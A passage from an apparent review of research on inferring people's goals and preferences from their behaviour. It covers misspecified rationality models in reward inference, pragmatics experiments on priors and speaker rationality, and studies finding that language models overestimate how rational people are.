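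Hong and colleagues then give conditions that rule out such people. The main one is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person turn away from it. Somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. The technical name is strong log-concavity. If both the real person and the model satisfy it, then

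expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average difference between the probabilities of the person's choices and the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant c is larger when behaviour identifies the reward more precisely. The limit on the error therefore shrinks proportionally as the model of the person improves.

For short-sightedness, they also put a limit on D:

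D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discount rates. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the error in the rate is ten times smaller, but the limit rises to 500. These limits are very loose, since D would be only 1.6 even if a person always took the same action and the model gave all five equal probability. The formula guarantees that the error shrinks as the model improves, but it may not be much use for estimating how large the error is at any given point.

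Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative about the size of the error. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer reward of 1. The researchers made this person increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly overconfident about controlling where they went. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with D.

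They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The interpreter had to infer the pad's location. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an interpreter that assumed skilled play could easily mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers trained a model to imitate the ten players and mixed it with a near-perfect player in varying proportions. The interpreter's error fell as its model became more like the real players.

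Some fall was expected, because the mixture ended with the same imitation model that stood in for the players. The more useful finding is that no slightly wrong model along the way produced a terrible answer.

Hong and colleagues sound much more hopeful than Skalse and Abate, but their results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and in these experiments the interpreter had to infer a single number. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, and object that in most real cases several fit equally well. They also think strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. A rough model of the person can therefore be good enough when the designer already knows nearly everything about the goal, but it is much riskier for an assistant that has to infer a stranger's goals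 from their email.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The results so far assume that the person's way of choosing doesn't change. But somebody with a new film subscription may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers. What an onlooker can learn from such a person depends heavily on which of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two assumptions holds.

If the viewer's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the onlooker can learn which genre the viewer likes best by guessing whichever one the viewer chose last. The onlooker's total loss will be at most slightly larger than the viewer's own loss while learning.

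No method is guaranteed to learn more than this. A viewer who watches thrillers every night may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like every genre equally. Neither viewer has any shortfall, so their behaviour cannot be used to tell them apart. An assistant that knew only their favourite would not know what to suggest when thrillers were no longer available.

If the viewer's choices instead approach the Boltzmann rule, the onlooker can recover the strength of every preference. It counts how often the viewer picks each genre, takes logarithms and divides by β. For example, if the viewer settles into choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 1 more to the viewer than comedies. If the viewer learns fast enough, the onlooker's average error shrinks towards zero.

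β must be known for the method to get the sizes right, and the method's guarantee is weaker when the viewer rarely picks some of the genres. It also depends on the viewer making apparent mistakes at a steady rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule describes people's limits poorly, since following it exactly would require knowing the exact value of every option.

### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

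If one simple model of choice is wrong, an interpreter can consider several and infer which one applies. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried this with false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They modeled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the discount rate.

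With k at 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, more than the $3.23 that $100 in 30 days counts as. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on the thirtieth day.

Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model without temptation has trouble explaining either path, because Alice could have gone to a nearer branch of the doughnut shop if she wanted doughnuts, and Beth could have taken a shorter route if she wanted the café.

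Because the interpreter accounts for tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise together, it can explain the same walk in quite different ways. Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In one test, the model was given observations of a person who chose doughnuts twice and once took the longer route to the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The 0.59 rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise.

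The researchers had no true preference to check this against, so they asked 50 people. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, even though the person chose another option most often. The reported margin of error was 7 points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split.

Other participants explained single walks. A group of 120 who had already seen the person choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71, who saw a walk with no background, more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference. People were apparently less likely to attribute the choice to weakness of will without evidence about the person's habits. The interpreter's top three explanations for each walk matched the participants'.

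This is reasonable evidence that the interpreter's inferences resemble an onlooker's, but the onlookers could be wrong too. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

### Irrational people can be easier to read

Five years later, in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated every person, so they knew each one's true reward function. They gave each simulated person one of eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and random noise. Most of the tests used 20 small artificial worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The interpreter was given up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

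When the interpreter had the correct model of the person, irrationality often helped. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, all but loss aversion, had at least one setting in which the interpreter learned more from the person's behaviour than it did from perfectly rational behaviour.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the manoeuvre doesn't reveal their preference. A short-sighted driver's behaviour does reveal it, because they merge if they care little about speed but swerve off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

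The simulation had four possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 0.25. The interpreter did no better than that when it observed the drivers who looked furthest ahead. When it observed the most short-sighted drivers, the typical probability rose to 0.50. A person who always takes the best action reveals little about the alternatives.

Chan and colleagues then had the interpreter assume everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their actual irrationality. Using the wrong model mattered far more than which irrationality the person had, and in some cases the interpreter did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, which resembles the late-night viewer, a simulated person looks only four steps ahead and takes a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. Assuming Boltzmann rationality, the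 interpreter infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the default model, because a β of 10 makes an interpreter very confident and the scoring method heavily penalized confident mistakes. A lower β would have reduced the penalty, as it did for the viewer.

More encouragingly, the interpreter often beat the default by a wide margin when it was given the kind of irrationality but not its degree. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming none. So a designer who suspects that people are short-sighted should probably include some short-sightedness in the model, even without a good estimate of how much.

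### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

An interpreter can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to communicate. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who simply pursues the goal, with a teaching person, who chooses actions to show an onlooker what the goal is.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and must infer whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person stay on the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.33 if the robot assumes a literal person, and to 0 if it assumes a teaching person. The second conclusion is far too strong if the person was just walking to work.

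Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never better than the opposite one when the person and the robot have the same payoff. The proof compares three pairs of situations.

1. A teaching person with a literal-minded robot does at least as well as a literal person with that robot, because teaching is by definition an improvement.
2. A literal person does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as with one that expects teaching, because the first robot responds in the best way to literal people.
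3. It follows that a teaching person with a literal-minded robot does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

The proof requires that the robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, and that real teachers help a literal-minded robot. To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan reused an experiment from 2016 in which 60 participants moved around a coloured grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points, while the other also earned a bonus based on how well a learner did after watching them.

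As the proof predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal-minded robot did with the teaching group. The literal-minded robot also did slightly better than the other robot with the teaching group, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was unexpected because the model of teaching came from earlier research and its settings had been chosen to match these participants.

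Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always do it in the way the model predicts. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model dropped to 90%, while that of the robot using the literal model hardly changed. The first robot was still the more accurate of the two in this simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

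Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that a robot should treat people's actions as signals so that people keep more control. Given this evidence, the proposal may work well for someone who knows that the robot is watching and how it will interpret their actions. For everyone else, it is probably safer for the robot to assume less about what their actions are meant to signal.

Milli and Dragan also showed that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. Their example uses abstract symbols, but it works equally well with the shared folder. Three managers want the folder reorganised, of whom two say "sort" and one says "tidy". Six others want the old files deleted, of whom two say "tidy" and four say "clear".

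Model A has these proportions right. Model B wrongly sets the share of people wanting deletion who say "tidy" at two thirds instead of one third. With an even prior, Model A gives deletion a probability of 0.5 after "tidy", and Model B gives it 0.67. Model B's estimate is more accurate, because two of the three managers who said "tidy" did want deletion.

Model B is more accurate only because the even prior is wrong too. Twice as many managers want deletion as want reorganising, and Model B's mistaken assumption about wording happens to offset the error in the prior. With a prior of two thirds for deletion, Model A gives the correct 0.67 and Model B gives 0.8, which is too high. A designer who improves the rationality model but leaves a bad prior in place can therefore make the system worse.

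### Options the person never considered

The list of alternatives can also be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the effects of this error using the reward-rational choice framework.

One paper gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper never notices a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging on the same shelf. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

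The error grows with repeated purchases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bargain hunter values the cheap packet at 1 more than the flashy one, and a lover of flashy packaging has the opposite preference. With β at 1, a robot that starts from even odds puts the probability that the shopper prefers flashy packaging at 0.73 after they buy the flashy packet once, and at 0.95 after they buy it three times. If the shopper noticed only the flashy packet, the probability should still be 0.5, because the purchases aren't evidence of either preference. The same problem can arise in software. A manager who has never found the archive button may delete old files every month, and an assistant could wrongly infer that they prefer deleting to archiving.

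Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of wrong list in four grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different one. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its conclusions. The median loss was zero for every kind of wrong list, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its plan.

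The averages differed much more. When the best route was on both lists, the robot tended to be overconfident if its list was too short and underconfident if it was too long, and these errors cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

In the worst category, the best route was missing from the person's list, and each list contained routes that the other lacked. Losses there could be ten times the largest losses in the two most similar categories. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst option on the robot's list under the true reward function, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of the truth.

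A small, natural mistake could also make the robot's plan much worse. In a fifth grid, the person assumed that every route had to end at the goal, because that is what "goal" usually means. The only such routes crossed lava, so the person took one. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and the robot's plan scored 0.666 less than it would have if the robot had known which routes the person considered.

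### Where the true goal comes from

To measure any of these errors, researchers must first specify what the person wanted. Chan and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves, Milli and Dragan paid participants two cents per point, and Hong and colleagues knew where the landing pad was. These goals may still be incomplete, since a participant may also have wanted to finish quickly or try something silly.

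Chan and colleagues explain why they didn't study real people's own goals. Researchers could ask participants what they want and compare the answers with their behaviour, but they would have to assume the answers were unbiased, and they couldn't tell from the comparison if that assumption was wrong.

The same problem arises with the late-night viewer. The example's values, 5 for rest and half weight for tomorrow, were assumed. Somebody who valued rest at 2.5 and gave tomorrow its full weight would also watch on 62% of evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that observing more evenings would not distinguish the two viewers. The first would probably be grateful for a reminder to go to bed, and the second would find it annoying.

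The assistant could ask, but the viewer may answer differently at eleven at night than at eight the next morning. Simulations can measure how much an assistant loses by acting on the wrong answer, but only after a researcher has decided on other grounds which answer is right.

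## Experiments on the priors and rationality that people assume in one another

A designer who doesn't want to guess a prior or a rationality parameter could try to measure the ones people use when they interpret each other. People usually understand each other well enough, so their assumptions seem like a sensible starting point. If experiments could determine both the prior and the parameter, choosing them would be an empirical question and wouldn't require a judgment about the principal.

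### Measuring the prior with an unknown word

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the parts of an RSA model on separate groups of people. Each participant saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and placed bets on the answer to one question.

- One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. This tested the likelihood.
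- Another group imagined that a speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. An unknown word carries no information, so these bets gave the prior.
- The last group read a real word, such as "blue", and bet on the object. This tested the posterior.

In the model, speakers prefer words that fit fewer objects. "Circle" fits one object here and "blue" fits two, so someone who means the blue circle says "blue" only a third of the time. Someone who means the blue square says it half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. With an even prior, a listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.60. If the listener thinks the speaker is twice as likely to mention the circle as the blue square, that probability drops to 0.43.

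The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Of the model's inputs, Frank and Goodman measured only the prior. In their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, they explain that they set alpha to 1 and treated every word as equally costly.

Much of the fit also came from easy cases, such as when only one object is blue and anybody who knows the word will pick it. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation with listeners was 0.87. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17% of the original trials. They reran the game with more of these cases and compared RSA with a simpler listener that combines the literal meaning with the measured prior without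 reasoning about the speaker.

The simpler listener did slightly better overall, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. It did much better where the two models' predictions differed, with 0.84 against 0.69. One display showed two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word was "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so with an even prior RSA gives the mitt a probability of only 0.24. But the mitt stands out, and 69% of people chose it when they couldn't make out the word. With this as the prior, RSA gives the mitt 0.58 and the simpler listener 0.69, while 79% of listeners picked it.

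When one word singled out the object, speakers usually chose it, but listeners rarely took advantage of this. In a later version, the researchers told participants that a bomb was about to go off and that a member of the bomb squad was helping them disarm it. Listeners still picked the object RSA favours only 61% of the time after a colour word and 37% of the time after a shape word in the cases that reasoning could solve.

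One-off games with strangers on the internet may not bring out people's best reasoning, but the results still raise a question about what alpha measures. The simpler listener is RSA with alpha set to 0, so a designer who fitted alpha to the listeners' answers would get a low value and underestimate how carefully the speakers chose their words.

### When people set the measured prior aside

When people interpret the word "some", they rely on the prior much less than RSA predicts. In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) first asked 60 people to guess how many of 15 objects would sink, break or stick to a wall in 90 different situations. Other participants then read a witness's report, such as "Some of the marbles sank", and judged how many had sunk.

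If nearly everyone expects all the marbles to sink, the basic model predicts that reading a witness's statement that "some" sank will hardly change their minds. But when the prior probability that all sank was 10 percentage points higher, the probability people gave to "all" after reading "some" was only about 0.6 points higher. When the witness said something irrelevant, such as "What a stupid thing to do", people's guesses followed the prior closely, so they had not forgotten how marbles behave.

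The "wonky worlds" model, in which an odd remark can make a listener fall back on a uniform prior, reduced the average squared error in the predicted number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15. It fitted best when the listener initially gave an abnormal situation a probability of 0.5. Another 60 people rated whether the objects in each story were normal, and their ratings followed the pattern the model predicted. When told that "some" of the objects sank, people had more doubts about objects that hardly ever or nearly always sink than about those in between. Degen and colleagues had not used these ratings to fit the model, so the ratings are good evidence that listeners come to suspect an abnormal situation.

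The figure of 0.5 is harder to accept. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, point out that the model no longer uses the prior the researchers measured. Suppose people give a probability of 0.99 that all 15 marbles will sink. Averaging this equally with a uniform prior over the 16 possible counts lowers it to 0.53. It would be strange for people to consider an abnormal situation as likely as a normal one, yet ignore it when asked what they expect. Cremers and colleagues suggest that the parameter may instead measure how far people neglect what they know.

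As with the cookies, a uniform prior depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Once the listener knows that at least one marble sank, a uniform prior makes the probability that they all sank 1/15 if the question is how many sank, and 1/2 if the question is whether they all did.

A listener can also doubt the speaker's rationality. Suppose the listener thinks that all the marbles sank with probability 0.8, and that this speaker would say "some" in that case only 10% of the time. If the speaker always says "some" when only part of the set sank, the posterior for "all" is 0.08 / 0.28, or 0.29. A listener who replaces that prior with an even one, but thinks the speaker would say "some" of a full set 40% of the time, also arrives at 0.29. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the listener trusted the prior and the speaker or doubted both.

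In *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, He and Kaiser (2025) compared models that revise the shared background, the speaker's rationality, or both. In the model that revises both, lower speaker rationality went with less suspicion of an abnormal world, which makes sense if either can explain an odd remark.

### Mary, Peter and the soup

A strong prior can make the basic RSA model predict readings that nobody seems to have. Suppose Mary and Peter nearly always go out together, and someone who is asked which friends came to a party answers "Mary came". Most people would take this to mean that Peter didn't.

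The basic model can predict the opposite. A literal listener who hears "Mary came" will already assume that Peter came too. If he did, the speaker can save the effort of mentioning him. If he didn't, the short answer would mislead, so the speaker has reason to add "but not Peter". The short answer is therefore evidence that both came.

Hearing "Mary came" raises the probability that Peter came from 0.90 to more than 0.99 when alpha is 3, adding "and Peter" has a cost of 0.5, and adding "but not Peter" has a cost of 1. If the prior is 0.50 instead, the same words lower the probability to 0.33. With these costs, the effect reverses at a prior of 0.62.

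Cremers and colleagues tested this with a story about a customer who buys a sandwich and may add soup. They varied the price of the combination, so that the soup was sometimes free and sometimes almost full price. Each participant first marked on a slider how likely the customer was to add soup. Some participants then read what the customer said when asked what she had ordered, and marked the probability again with their first estimate still on the screen. Others learned what the customer had bought and typed the answer she would give.

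Of the 147 people who read the answer "the sandwich", 15 raised their probability for soup. They tended to start with a low probability, whereas the model predicts increases for people who start with a high one, so the increases were probably mistakes with the slider. Priors did affect what people typed. When the customer had bought only the sandwich, people were somewhat more likely to state this explicitly if soup had seemed likely, as RSA predicts.

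The researchers then compared the two groups. None of the 72 people who knew that the customer had bought both items typed only "the sandwich". A Bayesian listener who knew how these people talk should have been almost certain that "the sandwich" meant no soup, however likely soup had seemed beforehand. Instead, each extra percentage point in the listeners' prior probability of soup added about half a point to their posterior.

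The speakers' behaviour didn't fit these listeners either. Since listeners thought soup was possible even when it wasn't mentioned, a speaker who wanted to save effort could sometimes have left it out. Nobody did, and fitting the model to this result required a cost of −8.9 for "the sandwich and the soup", which amounts to assuming that people greatly enjoyed typing the longer answer.

Cremers and colleagues conclude that either the speaker or the listener in this task (or both) departs from the rational rule, or that both are rational but lack some information about each other, such as which question the speaker is trying to answer.

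Some of the listeners' remaining belief in soup could be reasonable caution. Finding no such answers among 72 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and people who knew the customer had bought only the sandwich typed the bare phrase about as often as an explicit one such as "just the sandwich". A rational listener who started with a 0.90 belief in soup and allowed for a 4% rate would therefore end at about 0.42.

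Cremers and colleagues also fitted nine versions of RSA to both groups' answers. The table shows five of them, each with a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Version | What it assumes | Score with any costs | Score with equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RSA | The listener uses the measured prior | 659 | 674 |
| Wonky worlds | The listener may drop the measured prior | 492 | 591 |
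| Wonky worlds, revised | The listener keeps the measured prior but doubts that the speaker shares it | 561 | 670 |
| Lexical intentions | The speaker has either the plain meaning or "only the sandwich" in mind | 551 | 555 |
| Supervaluationist | The speaker avoids words that would give a false answer on either meaning | 492 | 514 |

The last column gives "the sandwich and the soup" and "only the sandwich" the same cost, which seems fair because the answers people typed for them averaged 35.8 and 35.7 characters. The wonky-worlds model ties with the supervaluationist version for the best score when any costs are allowed, but it scores worse than both the supervaluationist version and the one with lexical intentions when the costs are equal.

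The supervaluationist version does best because it includes a reading with "only" among the sentence's possible meanings. The listener doesn't have to work out that reading from the speaker's choice of words, so a strong prior can weaken the inference that there was no soup but can't reverse it. The model still needs a prior over questions, which the researchers fitted to the answers instead of measuring. The fitted prior was about 0.9 for the question of what the customer's whole order was.

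### People differ, and they adjust to each other

A model of the average person may describe very few individuals. In *Reasoning in Reference Games* (2016), Franke and Degen compared a model in which everybody reasons the same way with one that allows a mixture of literal listeners and listeners who think one or two steps further. The mixture model predicted people's behaviour better, especially the listeners'.

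In one of Franke and Degen's games, a message showing a red hat could refer to a robot or a green monster, both of which wore one. The sender could also have shown a green monster but had no picture of a robot, so a listener who considers the sender's options should choose the robot. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that listeners chose the right object in 77% of puzzles like this and in 57% of puzzles that needed another step. Individuals were fairly consistent, either guessing between the two candidates or choosing correctly at least three quarters of the time. An average of 57% would also result if six people in seven guessed and the seventh was always right.

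Some of the successes may not have come from reasoning about the speaker. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, asked participants to explain their strategy and found that visual features of the pictures in several earlier studies, including Franke and Degen's, let people choose correctly without such reasoning. With less biased pictures, performance depended on logical reasoning and on the ability to think about other people's minds, but not on working memory. A listener's low score could therefore mean either that they think speakers are careless or that they find the puzzle hard, so designers can't treat the score alone as a measure of the rationality people assume in speakers.

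Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating people's abilities separately. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (Liu and Demberg, 2026) studied how people react when somebody mentions something that hardly needs saying. Told that Sam paid at the supermarket, for example, some people will wonder whether Sam usually doesn't. Liu and Demberg predicted who would draw such inferences partly from scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and they estimated the model's parameters independently of the answers they wanted to explain. However, the parameter for individuals describes how readily a listener tries different interpretations, not how carefully a speaker chooses words.

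People also assume more or less rationality depending on who is talking. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, told some participants that an adult had sent the messages and others that a four-year-old had. In a typical puzzle, the message "red" fitted both a red square and a red triangle. The sender could have said "triangle" but had no message for "square", so a careful sender who said "red" must have meant the square.

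The researchers describe the listener's trust with a weight λ, the probability that the sender always picks the best message rather than any true one. For the red triangle, a random sender says "red" half the time and a careful sender never does. If objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the square is

P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × (1 − λ))

This is 0.67 when λ is 0, 0.80 when λ is 0.5 and 1 when λ is 1. As expected, participants favoured the square more strongly when they thought the sender was an adult. Individuals varied a lot in both groups, and the formula can't describe a purely literal listener, who would give the square only 0.50.

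Listeners can also judge a speaker less harshly when they expect less precision. Mayn and colleagues describe a study by Ip and Papafragou in which people distrusted native speakers who left out relevant information, but were more forgiving when the speaker was not very proficient in the language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) starts from evidence that the same doubt about a partner can lead people to rely less on what the partner says and put more effort into what they say in return.

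Mayn found that listeners quickly adapted to how competent a particular speaker seemed, but differed in their initial expectations and in how much they applied what they had learned about one speaker to the next. Listeners may also have put less effort into looking for an implied meaning when a speaker seemed less competent or cooperative.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Inverse planning models usually account for all mistakes with a single noise parameter, but people seem to recognise several kinds of mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a model with three kinds in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*.

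- **Mistaken goals:** a person stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may temporarily aim for "paer".
- **Mistaken plans:** the person thinks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts and then plans again, so they can run into trouble they didn't foresee.
- **Mistaken actions:** the person occasionally does something other than what they planned, such as dropping a block.

In one puzzle, an agent in a maze needed to collect more keys to reach a red gem. It used a key on the first door too early and got stuck at the second. People watching recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although the gem was now out of reach. The standard Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

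This happens because the Boltzmann model assumes that people work out the consequences of every move in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a planner would open the door too early 5% of the time if it wanted the red gem and 10% of the time if it wanted the yellow one. If both goals start out equally likely, seeing the door opened too early lowers the probability of red to 0.33. If a short-sighted planner would make this mistake 30% of the time when it wanted red, and the figure for yellow stayed at 10%, the probability of red would rise to 0.75. An assistant using the Boltzmann model might therefore fetch the yellow gem for somebody who wanted the red one and needed help recovering from the mistake.

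Across 16 maze animations, the model that allows for mistaken plans and actions had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. It matched their judgments best overall and when plans were mistaken, but did slightly worse than simpler models when the only mistakes were stray actions.

The experiment had correct answers, and participants earned more for giving the true goal a higher probability. But the researchers designed the agents' mistakes to be recognisable. They also fixed the list of goals in advance and did not study how people come up with such a list.

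### Who supplies the alternatives?

Experimenters can restrict a speaker to four messages, but ordinary speakers aren't limited in this way. Franke and Degen give the example of someone who says "I hurt my finger". Listeners assume it wasn't the thumb, because "thumb" is a short, familiar word that the speaker could easily have used. "I hurt my toe" rules out the big toe much less clearly, because "big toe" doesn't come to mind as readily.

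According to Tsvilodub and colleagues, modellers can write the list of alternatives themselves, ask participants for it, or have a language model generate it. They usually write it themselves, sometimes choosing the options that give the best predictions. Modellers often ask participants for priors but have rarely asked them for alternatives.

The choice of alternative utterances can hide a model's faults. Cremers and colleagues note that Degen and colleagues left "some but not all" off their list, which amounts to giving it an infinite cost. Adding it at a finite cost makes the basic model's predictions about the marbles even worse. When people typed answers about the sandwich, they used explicit phrases such as "just the sandwich" about as often as "the sandwich", which suggests that such phrases belong on the list.

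Free answers like these are a good way to find out what people might have said. A language model is cheaper and can handle new situations, but it may generate alternatives that the speaker doesn't know or wouldn't think of, as with the manager who had never found the archive button.

### What the measurements can justify

Of these settings, the prior in the reference game has the strongest support as a fact about people, because Frank and Goodman measured it in one group and used it to predict what another group would do. The rationality parameter has much weaker support. Frank and Goodman assumed its value, and Degen and colleagues, Cremers and colleagues, and Alanqary and colleagues fitted their rationality or noise parameters to the answers they were trying to explain.

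The measured prior records what people *expect* a speaker to mean, which may differ from what speakers usually mean. Suppose a survey finds that people expect nine in ten managers who ask for a shared folder to be tidied to want it reorganised, but the true figure is six in ten. With the likelihoods from the original folder example, the posterior for reorganising is 0.82 under the survey's prior and 0.43 under the true one. A designer could measure the popular expectation perfectly and still build an assistant that misreads most of the managers who use those words.

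The sandwich experiment shows a similar gap in real data. A system trained to match the listeners would learn to assign too high a probability to soup. An assistant that serves the speakers would do better to predict what they meant. The designer has to choose between these aims before collecting the data, because they require different measurements.

The choice of whose answers to include also matters. Sikos and colleagues recruited 4,642 people for their first experiment and excluded 1,137 who said they were not native or fluent speakers of English. This is reasonable in a study of how people understand English words, but an assistant's settings based on the remaining participants would not reflect any evidence about how the excluded people talk.

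Using different settings for each group would not remove the problem. Participants who gave less weight to the four-year-old's messages may have been right about four-year-olds in general. But if a particular child had chosen "red" carefully, to point out the square, those participants would still have treated the choice as partly random.

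## Experiments on language models as interpreters of intent

A language model told to "tidy the shared folder" has to guess what the manager wants, but nobody writes down a prior or a rationality parameter for it. If the model has anything equivalent, that came from its training, first on a large amount of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Researchers can estimate these assumptions much as psychologists do with people, by setting puzzles and comparing the answers.

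When somebody picks one film over another, the films may differ in thousands of ways, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which differences mattered. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models that must explain a choice in words reliably give reasonable explanations that suit the subject. The paper used this ability to improve preference learning in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. However, a reasonable explanation may not be the person's actual reason.

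### Predicting which gamble people will take

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' predictions with human choices in the choices13k dataset. The dataset contains 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for sure or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem. The researchers used the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

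The standard of rational choice was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In 2024, the researchers asked the models to predict what a participant would choose. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Who is choosing or predicting | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
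| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

All five models overestimated how closely people follow expected value, and the strongest models overestimated it most. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions then had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value, and its answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

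Reasoning did little to help GPT-4 Turbo predict people's choices. Its correlation with those choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but its average squared error also rose, from 0.14 to 0.16. This is partly because the models gave the same answer every time when they reasoned, so the researchers took a single answer, which amounts to predicting that everybody picks the same gamble. But when the researchers asked the models what percentage of people would pick each gamble, the results were similar, with only slightly lower correlations with expected value.

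GPT-4o also predicted what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for humans, and closer to what humans actually chose. The model could evidently represent a less rational decision-maker, but it didn't do so when predicting people's choices.

An assistant with this bias could misread an ordinary purchase. Suppose a customer pays $60 to insure a $600 laptop. Someone who maximizes expected value would do this only if they thought the laptop had more than a 10% chance of failing. The assistant might conclude that the customer distrusts the laptop and recommend a different one, when the customer just dislikes risk.

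### Working back from choices to preferences

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues tested inference in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It used 47 choices from a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues. In each, somebody picks one group of items over others, and the chosen group includes item X. People had ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The models compared the choices two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons for a full ranking.

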